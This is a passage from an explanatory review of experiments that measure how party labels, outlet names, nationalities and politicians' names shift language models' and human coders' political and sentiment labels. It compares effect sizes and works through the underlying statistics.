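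Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, and the score stayed at -5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so the difference between their scores was zero, as it should be. To test tone in the same way, a researcher would have a model rewrite a calm claim to sound exasperated, then rewrite the result to sound calm again, and compare the scores of the two rewrites.

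Comparing exasperated rewrites with calm ones works only if both contain the same unwanted changes. Corrected spelling is not a problem, because it appears in both. But if the exasperated rewrites also make the claims more extreme, and the calm ones make them milder, the comparison cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of the changed claims. A result from one exasperated phrase may also not hold for another, so researchers should write several exasperated versions of each claim and have people check them all.

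Topic framing is harder still to test, because alternative terms for a topic often carry a judgement or refer to slightly different things. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) replaced single words in German claims with more loaded or milder alternatives, to test whether this changed models' judgements of whether the claims were true. They began with 3,677 claims and kept only the 930 for which two people, checking in turn, agreed that the replacement left the factual claim unchanged. For example, "Hartz IV" could not replace "social assistance", because it was only one type of assistance.

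Five people then judged whether each change of wording moved the claim to the left or right. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.224, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pairs state the same facts, but there is no agreed answer to how far apart their ideology scores should be.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) covers both contested terms and political assumptions built into questions, and measures their effect on the model's own stance. Built-in assumptions are harder to use in a test of ideology scores. "Why has the minimum wage destroyed so many jobs?" presupposes that it has destroyed jobs, while "Has the minimum wage destroyed jobs?" does not, so a rater has good reason to score them differently. For framing, it is therefore often better to test whether the model's scores change more than human readers' scores do between the same two versions than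 to expect no change at all.

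## Experiments that add a party label to a statement

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) designed the Austrian party-label experiment for human coders in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*. Vallejo Vera and Driggers later repeated it with four language models.

In both experiments, raters labelled a statement's stance on immigration as positive, neutral or negative, rather than giving it an ideology score. A rater who reads a sentence as more hostile to immigration would probably also place it further to the right, but neither experiment shows by how many points.

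### Ten coders and 200 statements

The statements came from Austrian election manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed party names, references to neighbouring sentences and gender-sensitive language. Some statements express a clear position, such as "Migrants are part of our society" (translated from German). Others are vague, such as "We take a clear line in policy on foreigners and asylum."

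Each statement then appeared with one of four party labels or with none, chosen at random. The parties were the Greens on the left, the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) and the radical-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). Ten coders each read all 200 statements, which gave 2,000 labels, or about two for every combination of statement and party. The coders labelled each statement as positive or negative towards immigration and multiculturalism, or as neutral or unclear. In the examples in their instructions, accepting refugees counted as positive and demanding less immigration as negative.

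The Green party label raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points, and lowered that of a neutral label by 19 points and a negative one by 3. The Freedom Party label made negative labels more likely. The article's abstract mistakenly reverses this result, but the published coefficients clearly show it. The two mainstream party labels had no detectable effect.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders use the party to decide when a statement is ambiguous. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result. In the online appendix, they sorted the statements into clearly negative, ambiguous and clearly positive ones, and none of the six differences in party effects between these groups was statistically significant. Coders may therefore have taken the party into account for all statements, including the clear ones. An equal shift still changes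 more labels among ambiguous statements, because they lie closer to a cut point.

### The same statements and four language models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They gave the models the same instructions and examples that the human coders received. They had each model label all five versions of every statement ten times at temperature 0, and used the most common label for each version.

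The table shows how each party label changed the probability of each answer, in percentage points, compared with no label.

| Party label | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | -3.0 | -10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | -1.0 | -5.6 |
| People's Party | -2.2 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Freedom Party | -15.9 | -1.3 | +17.2 |

(Vallejo Vera and Driggers did not report the People's Party row or the neutral figure for the Freedom Party. Both follow from their published coefficients.)

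Every party label moved the answers towards that party's reputation on immigration. The effect of the People's Party label was small, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis included an effect for each statement.

The Green label changed the answers of the two Llama models more than those of the OpenAI models or the human coders. With the Freedom Party label, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were 26.8 and 24.9 points more likely than the human coders to call a statement negative. The label does not account for the whole gap, because the OpenAI models also gave more negative answers than the coders when no party was named.

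When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the Social Democrats' name to statements previously labelled without a party name, 18% of GPT-4o's labels changed from neutral to positive and none changed from neutral to negative. Random inconsistency would have produced some changes in each direction. Human coders' neutral labels changed in both directions at similar rates, which looks more like ordinary disagreement between coders than an effect of the party. The Llama models, and to a lesser degree the OpenAI models, were also more likely than people to change a neutral label to positive for the Greens or to negative for the Freedom Party.

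The labels affected statements with a clearer stance too. If a statement already seemed negative without a party label, adding the Freedom Party's name led all four models to call it negative close to 100% of the time, compared with 80% for people. The OpenAI models were also more likely than people to call a positive statement neutral when it carried the party's name.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers propose that party labels have this effect because models learn associations from the contexts in which party names appear in their training data. If a party's name often appears near discussions of discrimination, a model may carry that association over to a new sentence. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but their experiment did not test it.

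### Telling the model to ignore the party

Vallejo Vera and Driggers reran the experiment with an instruction to ignore the party mentioned in the prompt. The party effects kept the same direction and about the same size, though for the Greens and the Social Democrats the shift towards positive labels was larger than with the original prompt.

Two other prompts, which asked the models to answer as an "average citizen" or a "citizen with low information", also slightly increased the effects. None of the three prompts significantly changed the labels for statements without a party, so the extra wording did not make the models more positive about everything.

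The same problem could affect studies that rely on such an instruction, including Corti and Siraj's, although the newer models in their study may follow it better.

### Higher temperatures and less divisive statements

At temperature 0, a label that makes "negative" only slightly more likely than "neutral" can change the answer in every run. To check whether this explained their results, Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment at temperatures of 1 and 1.25. (Above 1.25, Llama 3.1 produced gibberish.)

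When the temperature was raised above 0, the answers varied more, as expected, and positive labels generally became less common. The party effects remained, mostly with the same direction and statistical significance, but their size changed differently across models. At a temperature of 1, for instance, the Freedom Party label had a more negative effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo than at 0, and a less negative one on Llama 3.1.

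The topic mattered more. Vallejo Vera and Driggers drew another 200 statements at random from a set of 12,329 taken from Austrian parliamentary debates and party press releases. The statements covered many policy areas, most less divisive than immigration, and most statements had no obvious party position. The researchers added the same four labels and found no systematic difference between the parties.

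Naming a party, whichever it was, still affected the OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave negative labels more often, and GPT-4o gave them less often. Researchers who compared only one party with the blind condition could have mistaken this for an effect of that party's politics.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that models use a party label mainly when they associate the party with a clear position. Both experiments fit this conclusion, but the second set of statements differed in more than topic, because it came from a dataset built to measure sentiment. A party's position on immigration helps predict whether its next sentence on immigration will be favourable, but it is much less useful for predicting whether its next press release will be positive in tone.

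Ideology scores are probably closer to the immigration case. Even on an obscure topic, a rater who knows Austrian politics has a clear expectation of where the Freedom Party belongs on a left-right scale. A party label could therefore change a statement's ideology score even when it doesn't change its sentiment label, though these results can't show whether it does.

### Whether models rely on labels more than people do

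Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that party labels influence models more than people, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the effect is calculated. In the table above, the Green label raises the models' positive labels by 13.9 points, less than the 22 points for people. An earlier version of the article, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), uses the same model labels but reports an effect of 45.6 points, about twice the human one.

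The 13.9-point figure comes from an analysis without statement effects, so it roughly describes the change in the share of all statements that the models called positive. That share rose from about 42% to 56%. Many of the 200 statements are so clearly positive or negative that no party label could change the models' answer, and these statements lower the average change.

The 45.6-point figure comes from the same analysis used for people, which includes an effect for each statement. It is a prediction for a single statement of average position. According to the published coefficients, the models would call such a statement neutral 77% of the time and positive 14% of the time without a label, and positive 60% of the time with the Green label. Ratings of such a statement can shift a lot, so 45.6 points is not the effect on a typical set of statements.

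The human figure of 22 points also appears to describe a statement of average position, because the coefficients in the 2017 study's appendix give almost the same result for such a statement. It is therefore fairer to compare the human figure with 45.6 than with 13.9. But researchers who label a whole corpus need to know the average effect across both clear and unclear statements.

That average can be estimated for people too. The appendix uses a close relative of the ordered logistic model in which the random noise follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The statements' own positions have a variance of 7.1, the Green label moves a statement up by 0.632, and the cut point between neutral and positive is 0.023. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the average change in the probability of a positive label is

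Φ((0.632 - 0.023) / √8.1) - Φ(-0.023 / √8.1) ≈ 0.585 - 0.497 ≈ 0.09

The Green label raises positive labels by about 9 points for people and 13.9 for models. The Freedom Party label raises negative labels by about 6 points for people and 17.2 for models. For the Social Democrats, the human effect is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so it is probably smaller than the models' 6.7. The People's Party effect in models, about 2 points, is too small to distinguish from the human one. The human figures are approximate because the calculation leaves out differences between coders.

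On this task, the four models relied on party labels more than the ten coders did. The difference was modest for the Greens and large for the Freedom Party. But ten coders are a small group, and another ten might have reacted more or less strongly to the labels.

### Why the coefficients exaggerate the difference

The gap between models and people looks larger in the coefficients than in these averages. In the matched analyses, the Freedom Party's coefficient is -2.77 for models and -0.80 for people, and the Greens' is 2.19 for models and 1.06 for people. Each coefficient is a change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a higher label divided by the probability of a lower one. The coefficients are scaled by the random variation in a rater's answers, so a more consistent rater gets a larger coefficient for the same shift.

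Models at temperature 0 have very little random variation. The human data contain disagreements among ten coders, and the analysis removes only the part that comes from some coders being more positive overall than others. Some of the gap between the coefficients may therefore reflect the models' consistency.

Taking a majority vote can increase a coefficient further. As an invented example, suppose a model calls a statement positive in 45% of its runs without a label and in 60% with the Green label. The coefficient for a single answer is

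ln(0.60 / 0.40) - ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 0.61

If a researcher runs each version 11 times and keeps the majority answer, the final label is positive 37% of the time without the Green label and 75% of the time with it:

ln(0.75 / 0.25) - ln(0.37 / 0.63) ≈ 1.6

The label has the same effect on each individual answer, but the coefficient has more than doubled and the difference has risen from 15 to about 39 percentage points, because voting turns a slight preference into a nearly certain answer. If each human coder answers only once, comparing the coders with the model's voted answers makes the model look more dependent on the label than it is.

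Voting across runs probably made little difference in the Austrian data, since Vallejo Vera and Driggers got similar results when they analysed the runs separately. Temperature 0 had already removed most of the variation that voting would. A fairer comparison between models and people could use single answers from the models at a normal temperature, or combine several people's answers in the same way as the models' runs.

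### Newer models and other kinds of label

The four models in the Austrian experiment are now old, and nobody seems to have published a replication with 2026 models. Related experiments suggest that newer models still react to some labels but not to others.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Over Logic?* that labels describing a comment's source influenced people more than models. They showed 505 Americans online comments on politically neutral topics. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. Depending on their group, participants were told that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or were told nothing about the source. They then rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

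Participants who believed that a human had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, gave comments with a fallacy an average rating of about 3.4. The averages in the other three groups were between 2.4 and 2.6. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels, and none of the differences between labels was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

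This rules out a general claim that models rely on source labels more than people do, but it doesn't contradict the Austrian results. A party's name is good evidence of what the party thinks about immigration, while the word "human" is poor evidence of whether an argument is valid. A rater who used labels only when they helped to predict the answer would react to the party's name and ignore the word "human". Researchers would have to give the same models both tasks to test that explanation.

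Party labels still affect some newer models. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered experiment in which models rated the strength of the same short policy arguments attributed to different organisations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average of 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to the College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.74.

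A general preference for Republicans would have raised the scores of both arguments. Loi's explanation is that the model marks down arguments that would be unexpected from their source, but the experiment can't isolate that cause. The source effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also depended on the argument. GPT-4o's source effects were small for every pair tested, but party labels affected it strongly in the Austrian experiment, so a model's sensitivity to sources may vary by task.

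Argument strength is less closely related to ideology than an immigration label is. The experiment also had no version without a source, so the results don't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the College Republicans' name raised it.

### The case for using the label

Calling these effects errors assumes that a rater should ignore the party, but Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that a label can make an answer more accurate if the model's information about the party is correct. Their example, which a reviewer suggested, is "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This could be a promise to help immigrants if it comes from a left-wing party, or to keep them out if it comes from a right-wing one.

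Bayes' rule shows how much a rational rater should rely on the party. It starts with the odds before reading the text and multiplies them by how much more likely the text is under one hypothesis than the other:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the text from a pro-immigration author / probability of the text from an anti-immigration author)

If the rater knows only that the author belongs to a party in which 90% of authors oppose immigration, the odds that this author favours it are 1 to 9.

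- **An uninformative text.** "We take a clear line in policy on foreigners and asylum" might be equally likely from either kind of author. The ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 9, and the rater should still be 90% confident that the author opposes immigration.
- **An informative text.** Another statement might be 20 times likelier to come from a pro-immigration author. The odds become 20 to 9, so the probability that the author favours immigration is 20/29, or about 69%.

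Without a party label, a rater might start with even odds that the author favours immigration. The informative text would raise those odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%, compared with 69% when the rater also sees the label. Both answers are correct given what the rater knows. If the goal is to measure the author's position, a cue effect of this kind reflects good reasoning.

Loi argues more broadly that when readers can't check a claim directly, the identity of the person making it is relevant evidence. If a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, it may suffer for taking that position, which gives readers some reason to take the argument seriously. Models sometimes produce this kind of reasoning. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for reforming Germany's constitutional limit on government debt at 0.65 without a source and 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian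 Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. The explanation in the model's output was that Lindner's change of mind made the argument more credible.

Loi still wants raters to judge separately whether a source would plausibly say something, whether the source is credible and whether the argument is strong, since the answers can differ. In the models' written explanations for the cases Loi examined, judgements about the source affected the score for the argument.

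### Why the defence fails when the target is the text

The same separation applies to political positions. Bayes' rule gave an estimate of what the author probably believes, given the text and the author's party. A rater who is scoring the position stated in the text has a different task.

In the informative example, the reader's remaining doubt is about whether the author really favours immigration. The text favours it whoever wrote it, so the correct label is positive with or without the party's name. A rater who changes the label from positive to neutral has let doubts about the author change the description of the text.

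The problem is worse in the uninformative example. The statement takes no clear side, so the correct label is "neutral or unclear", which the Austrian coders and models could choose. A rater who reasons about the author will be 90% confident in a negative stance solely because of the party's reputation, so the score contains no information about the statement.

Raters who score sentences closer to a party's reputation can also obscure where the party departs from its usual positions. The original texts in the Austrian study include a Freedom Party sentence supporting the successful integration of foreigners already living in Austria, and a Green sentence listing education, language skills and work experience among the most important criteria for admitting immigrants. Such sentences are the most valuable in the sample for a researcher studying such departures.

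Scoring labelled sentences one at a time can give the wrong result even when the goal is to estimate the author's views. Suppose the party label alone puts the odds that an author favours immigration at 1 to 9. The author writes two statements that are independent pieces of evidence, each 20 times likelier to come from someone who favours immigration. Together they raise the odds to 400 to 9, a probability of about 98%. But a rater who sees each statement separately, with the party's name every time, gives 69% twice, and the average would still be 69% after a hundred such statements. The rater has counted the party's reputation once for every sentence instead of once in total. Researchers who want to use the party as evidence should therefore score the texts without it and add it at the end.

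### Sentences that need a speaker to make sense

The sentence about taking care of the situation is a harder case because the party affects what the words mean. A researcher could reasonably define the text's position as what an informed reader would understand in context, and the party's name would then help the rater choose between two readings. For a researcher who wants only what the words state, the correct answer is "unclear".

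van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, used both definitions in an experiment with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and another 2,000 in the United States. Participants read a sentence attributed either to a named party or to "X" and judged the speaker's position. Some sentences gave a clear direction, such as a call to make immigration more difficult. Others, such as a call to implement the tax system differently, did not. Under the strict definition, the right answer for a vague sentence was "no stance". Under the lenient one, participants could infer a direction.

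In an exploratory analysis, participants read a stance into the vague sentences in about 85% of answers when they saw the party's name and in about 80% when they saw "X". The name made over-reading somewhat more common, but the rate was already high without it. Vague sentences are hard to label even when raters can't see the party, so changes in their labels are weak evidence of party bias unless raters have instructions for handling vagueness.

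Clearer instructions help reduce disagreement between raters in general. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had people and 13 language models repeat labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, and models and people tended to disagree on the same texts. When the researchers clarified a vague set of coding rules, agreement rose among people and between people and models. They did not test party labels, but their result suggests that a researcher should state whether raters are scoring the text or its author, and whether they may use the speaker's identity to interpret an unclear sentence.

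Ambiguity can explain some of the Austrian results. Many of the changes affected statements that the models had called neutral, and the models may have been using the party to choose between possible readings. Ambiguity explains less convincingly why the OpenAI models downgraded some positive statements to neutral under the Freedom Party's name, because they had already read those statements as favourable without a party label, though some may have been borderline cases.

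The four models' answers still depended on the party after the revised prompt told them not to consider it. This is stronger evidence of a mistake, since a rater who had used the label only because the original question seemed to allow it could then have stopped.

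## Experiments that change the speaker's name, nationality or role

There seems to be no published experiment that attributes the same text to people with different names, nationalities or occupations and measures where raters place it from left to right. The closest one changes the name of a news outlet. Several large experiments have changed names and nationalities, but they measured agreement, support or sentiment. A name, nationality or occupation is weaker evidence of an author's politics than a party label, and it is useful only to a rater who knows which politics it suggests.

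### An early study of debate transcripts

*Navigating the Ocean of Biases* (Jenny, Billeter and colleagues, 2023) used a 2023 version of ChatGPT to rate speakers in US presidential debates. The study sampled 150 excerpts, each about 1,900 words long, from the transcripts of 47 debates. The model gave each speaker an overall score and rated them on attributes such as clarity, confidence and evasiveness. The ratings measured how well the speakers argued, not their ideology.

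The speakers' names stayed in the transcripts, and Democrats and Republicans had of course said different things. A gap between the parties' scores could therefore come from the names or from the speeches. Jenny and colleagues used partial correlations to find out which rated attributes accounted for it. A partial correlation is what remains of the link between two variables once a third has been taken into account. For party (P), overall score (S) and clarity (C), it is

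partial correlation = (r_PS − r_PC × r_SC) / √((1 − r_PC²) × (1 − r_SC²))

Suppose, as an invented example, that party correlates with the score at 0.30 and with clarity at 0.50, and that clarity correlates with the score at 0.60. The numerator is 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0, so clarity accounts for the whole gap. Based on this kind of analysis, Jenny and colleagues argued that simple comparisons may overestimate party bias, because part of the gap reflects qualities of the argument that the model scores highly.

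The same model also rated the clarity, so if a Democrat's name raised the clarity rating, adjusting for clarity would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Most later studies avoided this problem by putting different names on identical text.

### Nationality and agreement

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Every model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a source such as "a person", "a person from China" or one of the four models.

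In the blind condition, average agreement was mostly above 0.9. This high agreement is less surprising given that the prompt for writing the statements asked for "what you think is the right position", so the collection contains views that models tend to favour rather than views from across the political spectrum. Because agreement was already so high, scores had much more room to fall than to rise.

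Agreement fell in all four models when the author was described as "a person from China". Over the whole collection, DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop from the blind condition, at 0.06. On Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza combined, the drop was 0.24 for DeepSeek Reasoner, 0.14 for Grok 2 and 0.03 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 0.05 was not statistically significant. Calling the author just "a person" changed the averages only slightly, so the drops came from the nationality rather than from mentioning an author.

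A general bias against Chinese authors doesn't explain the results well. Attributing statements to a Chinese author had no visible effect on environmental topics, and it very slightly raised DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement scores on Gaza. Scores also fell for American authors on healthcare. Grok 2 gave one statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare an agreement score of 0.95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA".

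Germani and Spitale suggest that models predict that people will share their government's position, and give lower scores to statements that depart from it. Loi gives a similar explanation for the effect of organisations' names on ratings of argument strength. The individual cases support Germani and Spitale's explanation, but they were picked as illustrations and can't show how common such large changes are.

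In one experiment, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation for the 0 was that the statement conflicted with the One-China Principle, which a Chinese author would be expected to support. Its output still described the statement as favouring independence. The model might well have given the same answer both times if asked to place the statement on a scale from unification to independence, even though its agreement score fell to 0.

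Even when a text does seem to move, agreement can't show which way. Suppose a rater's agreement depends only on the distance between the text's position p and the rater's own position m, both on a scale from 0 to 100:

agreement = 1 − |p − m| / 100

If m is 45 and agreement falls from 1 to 0.9, the text may have moved from 45 to either 35 or 55. It may also not have moved, if the rater simply trusts the source less.

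### Party leaders and simulated readers

Comparing readers on the left and right makes it easier to see which way a name shifts a post's perceived ideology. If a name makes a post look further right, readers on the left should support the post less and readers on the right should support it more. The Spanish experiment by Yeste and colleagues allows this comparison because it used 791 invented readers with different values. It showed posts without an author and under each of three party leaders' names.

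The researchers described each reader to the model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, with a short biography and a set of moral or cultural values, but didn't state an ideology. In a separate prompt, the model answered as each reader to place that reader on a left-right scale from 1 to 10. The model responded to each post as 300 readers, which produced 322,470 complete sets of four answers.

Support averaged 0.24 on the scale from -1 to +1 when no name was given. Naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered it by 0.10, and naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19. The table breaks these effects down by the readers' own left-right placement. Its last row shows the effect among left-wing readers minus the effect among right-wing readers.

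| Simulated readers | Sánchez (centre-left) | Feijóo (centre-right) | Abascal (radical right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (1–4) | -0.047 | -0.116 | -0.288 |
| Centre (5–6) | -0.123 | -0.121 | -0.195 |
| Right (7–10) | -0.129 | -0.049 | -0.072 |
| Left minus right | +0.082 | -0.067 | -0.216 |

The experiment can't separate two explanations for the signs in the last row. Sánchez's name may have moved posts to the left and the other two names may have moved them to the right, with Abascal's moving them furthest. Or readers may have placed the posts exactly where they had before and just disliked hearing from an opponent.

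All three names lowered support in all three groups. A shift along the scale can't easily explain this either, because it should normally raise support on one side and lower it on the other. Yeste and colleagues suggest that readers may see a post with a politician's name on it as a partisan act. Much of the overall drop came from the quarter of posts that were about corruption. On those, Sánchez's name lowered left-wing readers' support about as much (-0.338) as Feijóo's did (-0.329). On the other three topics, the name of the leader closest to each group had little or no effect, and Sánchez's name even raised left-wing readers' support for posts about the economy by 0.04.

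Yeste and colleagues also asked the model to place the leaders themselves, with no post attached, on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). Its median answers were 3 for Sánchez, 8 for Feijóo and 9 for Abascal. The model therefore associates each name with a left-right position, and adding the name to a post could shift the post's ideology score towards that position. Repeating the experiment with "Where does this post stand?" instead of the question about support would test this.

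The reputations that models attach to names can also go out of date. The researchers compared the simulated readers' ranking of the leaders with 48 monthly surveys of the Spanish public. Among right-wing respondents, the ranking matched every survey up to December 2024, but only 4 of the 20 since then, as Abascal gained on Feijóo. The model's training data ended in June 2024, which may explain the mismatch, though the timing doesn't prove it. If ideology scores lag in a similar way, a model that relies on the name might keep scoring a politician's new statements by their old reputation after they move to the centre.

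Most human research on political sources has the same limitation as these experiments. It measures people's opinions of a policy, which can change without affecting how left-wing they think the policy is. Yeste and colleagues cite studies in which a party label changed how people judged a policy, and in which the opposing party's label had a larger effect than their own party's. The simulated readers showed a similar pattern.

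### Politicians' names inside the text

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) varied the politician a sentence was about, rather than its author. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." Seven models labelled the sentiment towards X as positive, neutral or negative in six languages, producing nearly 25 million labels. The researchers had removed sentences that made sense only for one politician, so the label should be the same whoever X is.

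They measured how far it varied with entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of names for which a sentence gets each label, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

A label with a share of zero adds nothing. A model's inconsistency in one language is the average of H over all sentences.

As a small invented case, take two sentences and ten names. The first sentence is positive for eight names and neutral for two. With logarithms to base 2, its entropy is

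H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72

The model labels the second sentence negative for all ten names, so its entropy is 0, and the model's inconsistency is (0.72 + 0) / 2 = 0.36. The maximum is about 1.58, when the three labels are equally common.

Entropy doesn't measure which names get better labels or how far apart the labels are. It would still be 0.72 if the two neutral labels were negative. To look for a political pattern, Elbouanani and colleagues compared average sentiment across groups of politicians. The models rated sentences more positively when they named politicians from the left, centre-left and centre, and more negatively when they named politicians from the right and far right. On a scale from -1 to +1, Marine Le Pen averaged -0.28 and Donald Trump -0.23, while John F. Kennedy averaged +0.13. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic,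 Chinese and Russian, and they were also larger in bigger models.

The researchers also replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell, and the differences between political groups largely disappeared. They concluded that the politicians' politics was the main cause of the inconsistency. But an invented name also removes fame and personal reputation. Adolf Hitler had the lowest average of the politicians they singled out, at -0.81, which probably reflects his reputation more than his position on a left-right scale.

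Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, scaled the method up to 1.9 billion data points, covering 16 models, 984 politicians, countries and companies. They used artificial sentences in which the correct label doesn't depend on the name. For example, a sentence reporting that X hid business ties describes a conflict of interest whoever X is. Models again gave right-wing politicians worse labels and left-wing ones better labels. But the scores are relative, because for each sentence the researchers subtracted the average over all names and divided by the spread. The scores therefore can't show whether the models rated the left too favorably, the right too harshly or both. Because of the division, the scores also don't show how many labels changed.

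The direction of these effects on ideology scores is easy to get wrong. Because criticism of Le Pen usually comes from her left, a model that reads a neutral sentence about her as critical may place it further left, whereas naming her as the author would probably move it right. Changing the subject can also change the claim itself. "X's plan would help the country" is a right-wing sentence if X is Le Pen and a left-wing one if X is Sánchez, so a rater should score the two versions differently.

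Maab, Hassan and Haider (2026), in *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?*, measured left-right labels directly, but they also changed who the sentence was about rather than who said it. They took sentences from US news media and replaced the person or group with a pronoun or a vague description, such as "they" or "the movement" for "Black Lives Matter". For Qwen-14B, the model they analysed most closely, about 25% of the sentences received a different left, centre or right label after at least one of these edits. The label for whether a sentence was biased at all changed for only 4%.

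The 25% figure overstates the problem. A sentence that calls "the movement" a cult no longer identifies the movement, so its position may really have become unclear. Qwen-14B had also labelled only 48% of the original sentences correctly, and a model's low-confidence answers often change after any small edit. Without a control edit, nobody can tell how many of the changes the missing name caused.

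### News outlets and left-right labels

The most direct evidence comes from Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked models to classify news articles as left, centre or right, first without a source and then under the names of nine outlets: three left-wing (including The Guardian), three centrist and three right-wing (including Fox News). The main test used 4,500 articles and six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. They instructed the models to judge the text's language, tone and framing, so the outlet's name should have made no difference.

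In all six models, labels moved towards the outlets' reputations. Park and Kim scored the size of the changes from 0 to 1. A model would get 0.33 if every left-wing outlet moved an article one category to the left, every right-wing outlet moved it one category to the right, and the centrist outlets had no effect. Scores ranged from 0.27 for GPT-4.1 to 0.48 for Gemma 2. They count changes in any direction, including those unrelated to the outlet's politics.

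A separate score gives the share of outlet groups whose names moved a label in the expected direction. It ranged from 0.41 for Llama 3.3 to 0.61 for Qwen 2.5. A model that ignored the names would score 0.33, because "no change" counts as correct for centrist outlets. The names therefore did move labels towards the outlets' reputations, but far from uniformly.

Outlet names had more effect on articles without a strong slant. This is partly because the scale has only three labels, so a centrist article can move either way, while an article already labelled left can't move further left. Park and Kim think the scale doesn't fully explain the difference, because some models gave partisan and non-partisan articles nearly the same average score when no outlet was named. But a mixture of left-wing and right-wing articles also averages out near the centre, so the similar averages don't show whether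 they are right.

The models could be using what they have learned about each outlet's politics or just reacting to the words in its name. To test this, Park and Kim invented outlets. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "HuffGuardian" and "BreitWire", and others only sounded political, such as "Progressive Voice" and "Patriot's Chronicle". With labels coded -1, 0 and 1, right-wing names of the second kind moved Qwen 2.5's average 0.36 to the right but had almost no effect on Phi-4. The wording of a name alone can evidently shift some models' labels.

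A real outlet's reputation seems to affect the labels more than its current rating does. AllSides, which supplied the ratings, now places the Associated Press on the left but used to rate it as neutral, and the agency's name hardly changed the labels. Park and Kim attribute this to the rating change being too recent to appear much in the training data.

*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (2025) offers a reason why models might rely on outlet names. The models it tested had difficulty identifying an article's politics from its text, but could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name, so the name could serve as a shortcut. The same could apply to the names of well-known politicians, although an outlet's name may be a stronger cue in this task because people so often describe outlets as left-wing or right-wing.

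### Occupation and gender

No published experiment appears to give a speaker an occupation or social role and measure the change in a left-right score. It is therefore unknown how attributing a minimum-wage claim to a union organiser or a restaurant owner would change its score. The experiments with invented outlets suggest that there could be an effect, since "union organiser" has political associations, as "Patriot's Chronicle" does.

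Models associate occupations with political views. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer a political questionnaire while playing various invented characters. Models playing business-themed characters agreed less with statements that opposed buying and selling drinking water and land. But the study gave the occupation to the character the model played, and it measured that character's opinions rather than ratings of a text. Some of the character descriptions also contained explicit political cues, so the occupation alone may not explain the answers.

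The evidence on gender is also indirect. When Elbouanani and colleagues tested invented names, average sentiment was 0.03 for women and -0.01 for men, and Russian and other non-Western names scored somewhat lower. These differences are much smaller than those between famous politicians. The test measured how positively a model rates a sentence about someone, not how it scores the ideology of a text that the person wrote.

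Gender could still affect an ideology score, because in many countries it is weakly related to how people vote. Suppose that women's average position is 47 and men's is 53, and that a rater gives the group average a weight of one half. The same sentence would then score 3 points further left under a woman's name than under a man's. With the same weight, party averages of 25 and 75 would produce a gap of 25 points. A 3-point effect would be easy to miss in a single pair of texts, but an experiment with 100 claims, each rated under several male and female names, should be able to detect it.

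## Emotional tone and sentiment

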